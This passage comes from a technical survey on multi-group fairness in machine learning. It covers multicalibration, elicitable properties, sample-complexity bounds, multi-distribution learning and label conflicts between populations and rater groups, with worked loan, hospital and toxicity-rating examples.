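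The factor of 1/δ⁴ arises because the published algorithm sets τ to δ/4, and it seems avoidable. Once the forecasts are fixed, whether $f(\tilde p)$ is within ε of h on group g is no longer random. The proof only requires a positive probability that a real sample is both accurate and accepted, and a fixed τ such as 0.1 ensures this.

In the loan example, with a tolerance of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.05 and groups that make up 4% of applicants, the published settings and Hoeffding's inequality give each distinguisher samples of about five million applicants. Sleeping experts, the older method, would need about 11,000 in total, ignoring constants, so they are far better for the error rate. Rothblum and Yona's algorithm is still useful because it also works for losses, such as calibration, that sleeping experts cannot handle.

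Compatibility alone does not make a loss learnable in this sense. One minus AUC is f-proper, but like the false positive rate, it lacks uniform convergence because a sample may contain no one with the rarer label. The theorem guarantees that there is one ranking that is good for all groups, but not that a fixed number of cases is enough to find it.

### Infinite classes and many losses

Rothblum and Yona's learning theorem assumes finitely many groups and rules, because the method for outcome indistinguishability did. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, removed this restriction for the simplest distinguishers, which examine one case at a time and do not see the forecasts. They replaced the logarithm of the number of distinguishers with the fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for functions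 with values between 0 and 1. The result does not carry over directly to Rothblum and Yona's theorem, because its distinguishers examine several cases together and see the forecasts.

For decomposable losses the question is largely settled. Tosh and Hsu extended Prepend to infinite classes, and Okoroafor has since found the best possible rate. If $d_G$ and $d_H$ are the VC dimensions of the groups and the rules, the number of cases is of order

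$$\frac{d_G + d_H + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, when each group's excess loss is multiplied by its share of the population. Under mild conditions on the two classes, no learner can do better, even with unlimited computing time. For the unweighted guarantee used here, the same algorithm needs 1/γ² times as many cases. The factor falls to 1/γ if no case belongs to more than a modest number of groups and a program can list them.

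Okoroafor's algorithm has to search for a group and a rule together. Okoroafor proves that, unless P = NP, a fast method for searching the groups and a fast method for searching the rules cannot in general be combined into a fast joint search. For finite collections, Sun and colleagues show that the logarithmic dependence on the number of groups is unavoidable in general. None of these three papers covers non-decomposable losses.

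Other researchers have used the same idea to handle many losses at once. In Rothblum and Yona's algorithm, the loss affects the forecasts only through the distinguishers, so adding distinguishers for a second loss would produce forecasts that work for both. The user would apply a different f for each loss. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) develops this approach for whole families of losses, requiring the difference in loss between the predictor and each benchmark rule to be nearly the same with real and simulated outcomes. *Panprediction* (2025) adds groups, so the user can choose a loss and a group after training and convert the forecasts into competitive predictions without more data.

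Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that forecasts can compete with every benchmark rule under every loss and still be wrong on average. Suppose half of a population has label 1, in a pattern that none of the benchmark rules can detect. Forecasting 0.5 for everyone competes with all of them under a broad family of losses. Raising the forecast to 1 for exactly the people with label 1, and leaving the others at 0.5, moves every changed forecast towards the truth, so the forecasts remain competitive. But their average is now 0.75, although only half of the labels are 1. The stricter requirement, that losses match on real and simulated outcomes, rules this out. Casacuberta and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a form of calibration combined with accurate averages.

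## Calibration within every group

Overlapping groups can always share a calibrated predictor. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group, so that a share v of the members who receive forecast v has label 1:

$$\Pr[y = 1 \mid h(x) = v,\; x \in g] = v \quad \text{for every forecast } v \text{ and every group } g \in G.$$

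There is no benchmark class here, because the requirement compares forecasts with the labels themselves.

In the loan example, 87.6% of all applicants would repay, so a forecast of 0.876 for everyone is calibrated on the whole population. It is far too high for the self-employed, of whom only 37.5% would repay. Forecasting each group's own repayment rate also fails, because 100 applicants are both self-employed and under 25, and 60% of them would repay. If they get the under-25s' rate of 0.75, the forecast is not calibrated for the self-employed, because these 100 are the only self-employed applicants who get it and it is too high for them. A forecast of 0.375 is too low for them, and it is not calibrated for the under-25s because no other under-25s get it.

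### Why the true label probabilities pass in every group

The forecasts η(x) always meet the requirement. In any group, the members with forecast v all have label probability v, so the share of them with label 1, which is the average of their label probabilities, is also v. This argument applies to each group separately, so it doesn't matter how many groups there are or how they overlap.

A designer who doesn't know η(x) can correct the forecasts step by step. At each step, the designer looks for a group and a forecast v where the actual share of 1s, m, among the group's cases with that forecast differs noticeably from v, and changes the forecast for those cases to m. Here is the procedure applied to the loan example, with the under-25s, the self-employed and everyone as the three groups.

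| Latest correction | A only | A and B | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the overall rate | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Self-employed with forecast 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.876 |
| Under-25s with forecast 0.876 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.876 |
| Under-25s with forecast 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.876 |
| Self-employed with forecast 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.876 |
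| Everyone with forecast 0.876 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The procedure cannot cycle, for the same reason that Prepend could not under the error rate. Correcting a share P of the population lowers the average squared penalty over everyone by $P(v-m)^2$, and that penalty cannot fall below zero.

No other fixed forecasts based on the two features would pass with these three groups. Much coarser forecasts can be enough when there are fewer groups. For example, if the only group were everyone, the procedure would stop at 0.876.

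### Two certain outcomes with a variance of 0.25

Labels can take values other than 0 and 1, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. A hospital might want to forecast the median or variance of that number as well as its mean. Each of these is a property, meaning a number that summarises a distribution of outcomes. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) extends the definition to any property: among the members of a group who receive a forecast of v, the actual value of the property must be v.

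The true medians are calibrated in every group, just as the true means are. If exactly half of each kind of patient leaves within five days, then exactly half of any mixture of them does too.

The variance does not behave this way, as Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation*. In their example there are two equally common kinds of case, one always with label 0 and the other always with label 1. Each has a variance of 0, so the true variance forecast is 0 for both. But the cases with that forecast are the whole population, whose labels have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. (Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, misprint this figure as 0.5.)

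The example becomes a conflict between overlapping groups if each kind of case is a group and the whole population is a third. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) give this version in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*. To be calibrated within the two small groups, the forecast must be 0 for both kinds of case, but the variance across the whole population is 0.25, so the forecast is not calibrated there. A constant forecast of 0.25 is calibrated on the whole population but wrong in both small groups.

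The correction procedure never finishes on this example. It starts with both forecasts at 0, raises them to 0.25 to correct for the whole population, lowers each back to 0 to correct for the small groups, and then repeats these steps.

But the conflict arises only when calibration must be exact. Suppose the forecasts are 0 for the first case and 0.001 for the second. Because they differ, calibration no longer pools the two cases, and every forecast is within 0.001 of the actual variance in every group. The difference also identifies the case, so the variance forecast carries information about the mean. Calibration error can jump when two forecasts become equal, and the converse of Rothblum and Yona's theorem has to exclude this kind of behaviour. Separating the forecasts this way helps less when they must be round numbers. If only multiples of 0.1 are allowed, any fixed forecasts are off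 by at least 0.1 in some group.

### Elicitable properties

Noarov and Roth's main theorem is that, under mild conditions, a predictor can be multicalibrated for a continuous property if and only if the property is elicitable. A property is elicitable if there is a loss function for which, under every distribution, the property's value is the only forecast that minimises the expected loss. The mean is elicitable because it minimises the expected squared error. The median minimises the expected absolute error, and other quantiles minimise a version that penalises forecasts above and below the outcome at different rates.

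The theorem concerns only the predictor that gives every case the property's true value, and it gives the condition under which that predictor is calibrated on every population. Forecasts such as 0 and 0.001 are not the true variances, so they are not exceptions to the theorem.

The proof goes through convex level sets. A level set contains all the distributions for which the property has the same value, such as all those with a median of 5. It is convex if any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. An elicitable property always has convex level sets. To see why, suppose that distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$ both have the value γ, and mix them in proportions λ and 1 − λ. If S is the loss that elicits the property, the expected loss of any forecast c on the mixture is

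$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[S(c,y)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[S(c,y)].$$

Both terms are smallest at c = γ and nowhere else, so γ is also the mixture's value.

If a property lacks convex level sets, two cases are enough to break calibration:

1. Choose two distributions with the same value γ and a proportion λ for which the mixture has a different value.
2. Build a population with two kinds of case. The first has outcomes distributed as $P_1$ and makes up a share λ of the population. The second has outcomes distributed as $P_2$ and makes up the rest.
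3. The true forecast is γ for both kinds, so calibration pools them. The pooled outcomes have a different value, and the forecast is wrong.

If each kind of case is its own group, the same three-group conflict arises as before. These groups are much like the single-case groups in Rothblum and Yona's proof.

For the other direction, suppose the level sets are convex. Members of a group who receive the true forecast γ all have outcome distributions in the same level set, so their mixture is in it too. Continuity extends this from finite mixtures to infinite ones. The last step, from convex level sets back to a loss that elicits the property, follows from a 2014 theorem by Steinwart and colleagues. The theorem requires outcome distributions with bounded densities and a property that isn't constant near any distribution.

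Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, fails the test. It is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10% of losses on a loan portfolio. International banking rules now use it instead of a quantile to measure market risk. Suppose one kind of loan always loses \$10, and another has a 1% chance of losing \$100 and otherwise loses nothing. The worst 10% of outcomes average \$10 for each kind. In an equal mixture of the two, the worst 10% consists of the 0.5% of all loans that lose \$100 and another 9.5% that lose \$10, so the average is \$14.50.

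| Property | Loss that elicits it | Value after pooling cases with the same value | Calibrated in every group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Squared error | Unchanged | Yes |
| Median and other quantiles | Absolute error, or a weighted version | Unchanged | Yes |
| Variance | None | Can rise | Jointly with the mean |
| Expected shortfall | None | Can rise | Jointly with the quantile |

The variance and expected shortfall both rise because each is the lowest expected loss that a single forecast can achieve. The loss is squared error for the variance and a rescaled version of the quantile's loss for expected shortfall. One forecast for a mixed population can't do better than separate forecasts for its parts, and usually does worse.

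Noarov and Roth also apply their theorem to distortion risk measures, a large family of measures used in finance that reweight outcomes before averaging them. The only measures in this family with convex level sets are the mean, the quantiles and two close variants of quantiles.

### Predicting the mean and variance together

Variances do average correctly among cases with the same mean. For any pool of cases,

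$$\text{variance of the pool} = \text{average of the variances} + \text{variance of the means}.$$

In the example the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. If all the means are equal, the second term disappears.

Jung and colleagues therefore ask for a forecast of both the mean and the variance. Within each group, the members who receive the same pair of forecasts must together have that mean and variance. In the example, the true pairs for the two cases are (0, 0) and (1, 0). Because these differ, the cases are never pooled, and the true pairs pass in all three groups. The population's variance is still 0.25, but no forecast has to equal it. Joint calibration removes the conflict by changing the requirement, so the designer has to decide whether the new requirement is good enough.

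Joint calibration can be used to bound outcomes within each group. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least a share 1 − δ of outcomes lies within $\sqrt{\text{variance}/\delta}$ of the mean. If the forecast for a patient is a mean stay of 10 days with a variance of 1, then in every group the patient belongs to, at least 90% of the patients with that forecast stay between 6.8 and 13.2 days. Jung and colleagues also suggest that high-variance forecasts can show where the recorded features carry little information about the members of some group.

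Learning to forecast the mean and variance together is harder than learning to forecast the mean alone because the requirements are circular. The mean forecasts must be right among cases with the same variance forecast, and vice versa. Jung and colleagues' algorithm alternates between the two and provably stops after a limited number of rounds.

Noarov and Roth generalise the method to any property that becomes elicitable once another is known. With the mean m fixed, the variance is the average of $(y-m)^2$. With the 90% quantile q fixed, expected shortfall is the average of $q + \max(y-q, 0)/0.1$. Both are then ordinary averages, so if two groups have the same value, the combined group has it too. In the loan portfolio, the 90% quantile is \$10 for the first kind of loan and \$0 for the second, so the two kinds get different pairs of forecasts even though their expected shortfalls are equal.

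### How much data calibration takes

For elicitable properties, the true values are calibrated in every group, so no collection of groups makes calibration impossible, though achieving it can require a lot of data. Recent papers mostly measure a group's error by taking the gap between each forecast and the actual mean, weighting it by the share of the whole population that is in the group and receives that forecast, and adding up the results. A gap of 0.5 throughout a group that makes up 4% of the population therefore counts as an error of only 0.02.

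*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how many cases a learner needs to bring this error below ε in every group. Calibration on only the whole population takes about 1/ε² cases, because the learner can estimate the overall mean and forecast it for everyone. With a fixed number of groups, the number of cases still grows as 1/ε², because the learner can estimate the mean of each cell, although there may be as many as $2^{|G|}$ cells. If the number of groups grows even slowly as ε shrinks, the learner needs about 1/ε³ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors.

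A rough calculation explains the cube. If the learner rounds its forecasts to Q values, rounding adds an error of about 1/Q. Each value is then used for about n/Q of the n cases, so chance alone puts it off by about $\sqrt{Q/n}$. Keeping both errors near ε requires Q ≈ 1/ε and n ≈ Q/ε² = 1/ε³.

To prove that no learner can do better, the paper constructs about 1/ε kinds of case whose label probabilities rise in uneven steps. A small collection of groups ensures that only accurate forecasts are nearly multicalibrated, and forecasts that accurate reveal the exact pattern of steps. Learning this pattern takes about 1/ε² observations for each kind, or about 1/ε³ in total. The same rate applies to quantiles when the outcomes have bounded densities.

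Joint calibration requires more data. With $k$ linked properties there are about $Q^k$ possible combinations of forecasts, so the same calculation gives $1/\varepsilon^{k+2}$. Lu and colleagues prove that this is the right order, up to logarithmic factors, both for a quantile with its expected shortfall and for the mean, variance and skewness together.

Many of the algorithms with the best rates produce randomised forecasts, which can be hard to turn into fixed ones. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) illustrates this with the same two cases, whose labels are certain. For the case with label 0, a predictor forecasts 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 with probability 1/3. For the case with label 1, the probabilities are reversed. A third of the cases that receive the forecast 1/3 have label 1, and two thirds of those that receive 2/3 do, so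 the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But any predictor that always gives each case the same one of these two forecasts has a calibration error of at least 1/6.

Their solution is to estimate a range for each case's label probability and restrict the random forecasts to that range. The range is narrow for cases that appear often in the sample, so replacing their random forecasts with fixed ones changes little. It is wide for rare cases, but each of those has little effect on the total. Building a fixed predictor this way takes only about 1/ε³ cases, while the best earlier method needed about 1/ε⁶.

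A weaker guarantee, calibrated multiaccuracy, needs less data. It requires calibration on the whole population but only a correct average forecast within each group. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that it takes about $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ cases with randomised forecasts and, for moderate numbers of groups, about $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ with fixed ones. Randomised forecasts therefore need fewer cases than fixed ones to meet this guarantee, which is not true of full multicalibration.

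| Guarantee | Order of cases needed | For ε = 0.05, without constants or logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on the whole population | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised forecasts | $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ | 1,800 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed forecasts | $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ | 2,900 |
| Multicalibration for the mean | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Quantile and expected shortfall jointly | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
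| Mean, variance and skewness jointly | 1/ε⁵ | 3,200,000 |

A similar limit applies to forecasts made one at a time, with no assumption about how the outcomes arise. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error over T rounds must grow about as fast as $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million rounds, or an average of 1% per round. The error can grow slightly more slowly if the forecasts only need to be calibrated overall.

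Overlap does not explain why this problem is hard, since one of the paper's constructions uses only three disjoint groups. These groups depend on the forecast as well as the features. One contains the rounds where the forecast is well above the true label probability, another the rounds where it is well below, and the third the rounds where it is close. For a fixed number of groups that depend only on features, running a separate calibration method for each combination of group memberships avoids the extra error, however the groups overlap.

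Hu, Luo and colleagues give an online method that works for every elicitable property. Under an error measure based on squared gaps, its total error over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{1/3}$. The general method in Noarov and Roth's 2023 paper guaranteed about $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, the newer rate gives 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The newer method also avoids checking every group in turn, as long as a suitable learning algorithm for the collection of groups is available.

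## When two populations label the same case differently

The proof that groups cannot conflict over counted errors relied on a case having the same label probability in every group that contains it, and so did multicalibration. This holds when the groups are parts of one population, so such groups can conflict only over their objectives. If each group has its own data or its own judges, the same case can have different labels in different groups, and then the groups can conflict even over the error rate.

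Suppose a northern and a southern hospital want to share a classifier that decides which lung scans get a second reading. Label 1 means a scan needs a second reading. Radiologists in the north always ask for a second reading of a certain type of small nodule, and radiologists in the south never do. They agree about all other scans. The classifier's only input is the scan, and these nodules look the same at both hospitals.

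For these scans, the label depends entirely on which hospital sent them. These hospitals judge the same scan differently, but populations can also differ in how often a given scan turns out to be cancer. If the label recorded that outcome, a nodule that looks the same on a scan might be more likely to be labelled cancer in a mining region than elsewhere, because the scan does not show how much dust a patient has breathed in.

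### The size of the conflict

Let $m_1$ be the share of the northern hospital's scans that show the nodule, and $m_2$ the share of the southern hospital's. Suppose the benchmark class contains each hospital's own labelling, so both standards are zero. A classifier that gives the nodule label 1 with probability p, and labels everything else correctly, has an error rate of $m_1(1-p)$ in the north and $m_2 p$ in the south. One falls as p rises and the other grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at $p = m_1/(m_1+m_2)$, which gives

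$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1+m_2}.$$

A fixed classifier must choose p = 0 or p = 1, so the best it can do is $\min(m_1, m_2)$. These are the options if the nodule appears in 20% of northern scans and 5% of southern ones.

| Decision on the nodule | Error in the north | Error in the south | Larger excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always label 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always label 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
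| Label 1 with probability 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Randomising helps most when the case is equally common in both populations, where it halves the excess. It helps very little when the case is much rarer in one of them.

A fixed classifier can do better if the disagreement covers several kinds of case. If there were ten equally common types of nodule, it could label eight types 1 and the other two 0, and each hospital would again have an error rate of 0.04.

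Radiologists within a hospital may also disagree with each other. Suppose they give the nodule label 1 with probability $\eta_1$ in the north and $\eta_2$ in the south. Predicting the worse label instead of the better one increases expected error by $m_1|2\eta_1-1|$ in the north and $m_2|2\eta_2-1|$ in the south. These increases replace $m_1$ and $m_2$ in the formulas, and there is a conflict only if one probability is above 1/2 and the other below. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, label 1 is better for both hospitals.

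Forecasts are less forgiving. Under the squared penalty each hospital wants its own label probability as the forecast, so any difference between the two creates a conflict. Setting the two excesses equal, as before, gives

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{m_1 m_2(\eta_1-\eta_2)^2}{(\sqrt{m_1}+\sqrt{m_2})^2},$$

which is 0.002 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6.

Merging the two hospitals' data hides the conflict without resolving it, because the most accurate rule on the merged data matches the labels of whichever hospital supplied more nodule scans.

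### Letting the predictor see who is asking

The conflict disappears if the classifier also receives the name of the hospital. Nodules from the north and south are then different cases, so the two populations no longer overlap and a combined predictor can apply each hospital's own rule.

Deng and Qiao (2024), in *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*, study this remedy for many populations at once. They replace each case x with a pair (i, x), where i is the index of the population it came from. Learning a separate rule for each of k populations would take about k times as much data as learning one. But many populations may follow the same convention, so Deng and Qiao assume that some small set of r rules contains an accurate one for each population. The learner knows neither the rules nor which population follows which. If d is the VC dimension of the benchmark class,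 the number of labelled cases it needs is of order

$$\frac{rd + k}{\varepsilon},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For 50 hospitals with three conventions among them, d = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is about 7,000 cases, compared with 100,000 for learning each hospital's rule separately.

The computation can be much harder than the data collection. Hospitals can be drawn as points, with a line between any two whose data no single rule can fit. Assigning one of r rules to each hospital then resembles colouring the points with r colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Graph colouring is NP-hard for three or more colours, and Deng and Qiao prove that finding r rules to fit all the data is also NP-hard when r is at least three. They also find that the problem is easier in some settings, such as when every population contains the same mix of cases, even if the populations label them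 differently.

Knowing the population doesn't always help, because sometimes only one decision can be made for a case. A social media platform that removes a post usually removes it for every reader, even if readers disagree about it. The hospitals could use two rules, but a patient who transferred from one to the other might then get a different answer about the same scan, which may be what they wanted a shared classifier to prevent.

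### Multi-distribution learning

When one predictor must serve several populations without knowing which one a case comes from, researchers usually aim for the lowest worst-case error. This is multi-distribution learning. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, list among its uses joint training by organisations that hold different data, and fairness in the sense of protecting the worst-off group. For k populations, the predictor h must satisfy

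$$\max_{i} L_i(h) \le \min_{h' \in H}\, \max_{i} L_i(h') + \varepsilon.$$

Under the multi-group guarantee, each group's standard can come from a different benchmark rule. Here a single rule h′ sets one standard for all the populations. Because h′ meets that standard, the aim is always achievable, although conflicting labels raise the error that the standard allows.

In the hospital example, the northern hospital's rule is the best single rule, with a worst error rate of 0.05. A predictor with an error rate of 0.05 in both hospitals would meet the worst-case aim exactly, although the multi-group standard is zero for both. The gap between the two standards can be much wider if one population is hard to predict, because that population alone then determines the worst-case standard, as the self-employed determined the largest raw loss in the loan example.

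*A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023) explains the usual method, which treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round, an adversary chooses how much weight to put on each population and a learner chooses a predictor, both adjusting to earlier rounds. The final predictor picks one of the learner's choices at random. With the two hospitals, the adversary settles on a weight of 0.2 for the north and 0.8 for the south. Both hospitals' rules then have a weighted error of 0.04, so the learner gains nothing by switching. It ends up using the northern rule 80% of the time and the southern rule 20% of the time, as in the table above.

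### Why a good fixed classifier is hard to find

This game produces a lottery over rules. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, ask whether a fast algorithm can replace the lottery with a fixed classifier. Drawing one rule and keeping it does not work. Suppose there are ten populations, each consisting of a single case with label 1, and ten rules, each of which mislabels a different one of these cases. The lottery has an expected error rate of 10% in every population, but any rule drawn from it is always wrong in one of them.

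A fixed classifier can choose a label for each case separately instead of copying any one rule. But Larsen and colleagues prove that choosing well is computationally hard in general. Their proof uses pairs of populations that contain the same cases, all equally common. Every case has label 1 in one population and label 0 in the other. If a fixed classifier labels a share q of these cases 1, its error rates in the two populations are 1 − q and q. The larger error rate is at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if the classifier labels exactly half the cases 1.

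That is easy for one pair but may be impossible for several. Suppose we have three cases, a, b and c, and three pairs of populations, whose cases are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. There are only two labels, so the classifier must give two of the three cases the same one. It is then always wrong on one population in the pair that contains those two cases. Choosing each label by a coin toss would keep the expected error rate at 1/2 in all six populations.

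Dividing cases into two halves so that every set in a collection is split as evenly as possible is a known problem called discrepancy minimisation. Charikar, Newman and Nikolov proved in 2011 that it is NP-hard to distinguish between two kinds of collection, each with n sets drawn from n cases:

- Some division splits every set exactly in half.
- Every division leaves some set with at least $c\sqrt{n}$ more cases on one side than on the other, where c is a fixed constant.

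Larsen and colleagues turn each set into a pair of populations. For a collection of the first kind, some fixed classifier has a worst error rate of exactly 1/2. For the second kind, every fixed classifier has a worst error rate of at least

$$\frac12 + \frac{c}{2\sqrt n}.$$

A fast algorithm that always found a nearly optimal fixed classifier could therefore tell the two kinds apart. No such algorithm exists unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

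More data would not help, because the result holds even if the learner knows all the populations exactly. A fast way of finding the best benchmark rule for any one dataset would not help either. No predictor can bring the worst error rate on the hard populations below 1/2, but Larsen and colleagues show that the difficulty also arises at lower error rates. They add a common case that every population labels 1, so the populations disagree on a smaller share of cases.

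The theorem concerns small margins, though. If the designer tosses a coin once for each case and keeps the result, the share of cases labeled 1 in a set of 10,000 will typically be within about half a percentage point of 50%. For a set of 100 cases, the typical gap is five points. So when populations disagree about many cases, none of them common, the designer can easily find a fixed classifier nearly as good as the lottery. It is hard to close the remaining gap, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$ for a set of $n$ cases.

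### When the populations agree about labels

The hardness proof needs populations that label the same case differently. If every case has the same label probability in all of them, Larsen and colleagues can turn the lottery into a fixed classifier efficiently:

1. Run an existing learner to obtain a lottery over rules.
2. Draw about 1/ε² labelled cases from each population. If the labels of a case lean clearly one way, give it that label permanently.
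3. For every other case, draw a rule from the lottery once and keep the label it gives.

The labels from the second step suit every population, since the better label for a case is now the same in all of them. The remaining cases are either rare or almost equally likely to have either label, so each has little effect on any error rate, and the effects of the random choices roughly cancel out. The proof assumes finitely many possible cases, but the running time grows only with the logarithm of their number, because a short formula can generate the random choices when needed.

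The second step would go wrong with the two hospitals. The nodule's labels lean clearly towards 1 in the north and clearly towards 0 in the south, so the method would keep whichever label it processed first.

Groups within a single population satisfy the condition automatically. Okoroafor shows that a learner can produce a fixed predictor with about as many labelled cases as it needs for a randomised one, for the multi-group guarantee under losses such as the error rate. This result requires the cases to have an order that a computer can work out, such as alphabetical order.

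### How much data several populations take

The table gives approximate total sample sizes across 50 populations, for a benchmark class with VC dimension 100 and a tolerance of 0.05. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| What the learner can assume, and what it must output | Order | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| One rule is perfect in every population | (d + k)/ε | 3,000 |
| One rule is best everywhere, but labels are noisy | d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε) | 22,000 |
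| The same, judged against each population's own lowest error | at least the above + k√d/ε | 32,000 |
| Nothing about the labels; a randomised predictor | (d + k)/ε² | 60,000 |
| Nothing about the labels; one fixed rule from H | at least dk/ε² | 2,000,000 |

Zhang and colleagues proved the last two results, which are the only ones that allow the populations to prefer opposite labels for the same case. Their method uses the cases it has already seen to choose which population to sample next, so it can concentrate on the difficult populations. The last figure applies only if the predictor must be one of the benchmark rules, and a fixed predictor from outside H might need far fewer cases.

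The second and third rows come from *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026), where the learner may output a different classifier for each population. For a single population, moderate label noise hardly changes the amount of data needed, which is still of order d/ε. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that the analogous bound for several populations, (d + k)/ε, is impossible.

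The learner needs the extra data to check its classifier in every population, since a classifier that works in 49 populations may fail in the fiftieth. Finding out whether the error rate in a population is 25% or 30% takes on the order of 1/ε² cases from that population. The only way to avoid these checks is to learn each population separately, which takes less data when d is below about 1/ε. The third row is the closest to the multi-group guarantee, because each population has its own standard. It requires more data because the learner doesn't know those standards in advance.

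### Raters who disagree about the same posts

Conflicting labels are easy to find where the label is a human judgement. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 people in the United States to rate how toxic social media posts were towards one of eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Six people rated each post from 1 to 5, three from the group it was about (the ingroup) and three from outside it (the outgroup). The dataset has 6,822 posts and about 40,000 ratings. The posts were machine-generated, and most came with an invented conversation around them.

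In 27.5% of cases, the ingroup and the outgroup disagreed about whether a post was toxic. Outgroup raters rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than ingroup raters did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic.

With only three raters on each side, some of this disagreement must be luck. If every rater, ingroup or outgroup, had the same 20% chance of calling a post toxic, the two sides' majorities would still differ on about 19% of posts. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, examined four datasets of this kind and found that with only about five raters per item, some of the disagreement does not match any possible division of the raters into groups. They estimate that about 20 raters per item are enough. But luck would not consistently shift the ratings in one direction, and Suvarna and colleagues found statistically significant differences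 between the two sides.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a better-sampled study, also found differences, but small ones. The researchers recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and collected at least 20 ratings for each of 1,000 AI-generated images. When a woman and a man rated how harmful an image was to them, the woman gave the higher score with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. A Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57. The usual gap may be even smaller, because the researchers favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

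People within a group disagree too. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQ+ and female raters about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement within each community was between 0.06 and 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is tiny, but the low agreement suggests that a community's label probability for such posts may often be near 1/2.

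The size of the conflict depends on how much the members of each side agree with one another. In the ModelCitizens data, both sides rated the same posts, so $m_1$ and $m_2$ are equal. Suppose that all the disagreement on 27.5% of posts were real. If each side were unanimous about those posts, the best compromise would leave both sides almost 14 percentage points above their standards. If each side were split 60 to 40, in opposite directions, the best compromise would leave them less than three points above.

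Suvarna and colleagues avoid a compromise by treating the ingroup's labels as correct. They trained the same language model on three versions of the labels and tested each resulting model on 669 posts. The model matched the ingroup's labels on 75.2% of posts when trained on those labels, 74.9% when trained on the majority view of all six raters, and 72.3% when trained on the outgroup's labels. The first two results differ by about two posts.

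## What can still be promised when groups conflict

When ε\* is above zero, a designer must make a weaker promise or a different one. The 80/20 population is a hard test for any such promise. Groups A and B each have a rule with a balanced error rate of 1/18, but the two rules give opposite labels to the 200 people the groups share. If a predictor gives label 1 to a share p of those 200 people and labels everyone outside the overlap correctly, its balanced error rate is (1 + 8p)/18 for A and (9 − 8p)/18 for B.

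### Counting every mistake equally

The simplest change is to measure the ordinary error rate, under which groups never conflict. A and B then both have an error rate of 0.1 whatever p is, and no predictor can do better for either group.

But A's false positive rate is still p, which can be as high as 1. *Panprediction* proves that a designer can meet the error rate guarantee by taking one suitable set of forecasts and giving label 1 wherever the forecast is at least 0.5. In the 80/20 population, the probability that the true label is 1 is exactly 0.5 in the overlap, so with accurate forecasts this rule gives label 1 to all 200 shared people, including all 100 members of A whose true label is 0. If label 1 meant "operate", every healthy member of A would have an unnecessary operation, even though A's error rate would be as low as possible.

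Every p gives the same error rate here, so the designer could choose p = 1/2 and split the mistakes evenly without raising either group's error rate. This works only because the labels in the overlap are evenly balanced. If 51% of the shared people had label 1, an even split would raise both groups' error rates by 0.002, which most designers would accept. If 70% had label 1, the increase would be 0.04.

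### Sharing the harm

A designer who still cares about the balanced error rate can minimise the larger of the two groups' excesses. In the 80/20 population, this means tossing a coin for each shared person, which gives both groups a balanced error rate of 5/18, or 4/18 above their standard.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for a closely related problem, minimising the largest group loss itself. The algorithm is a repeated game like the one used in multi-distribution learning. After each round, the weights of groups with higher losses grow faster. For two groups, about 3,500 rounds bring the largest loss within 0.01 of the lowest possible.

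On the 80/20 population, the learner would pick A's rule until B's weight exceeded A's, then switch to B's rule, and so on. Prepend also alternates between these two rules, but the game weights all its rounds equally, so the result is close to choosing between the rules by a fair coin toss.

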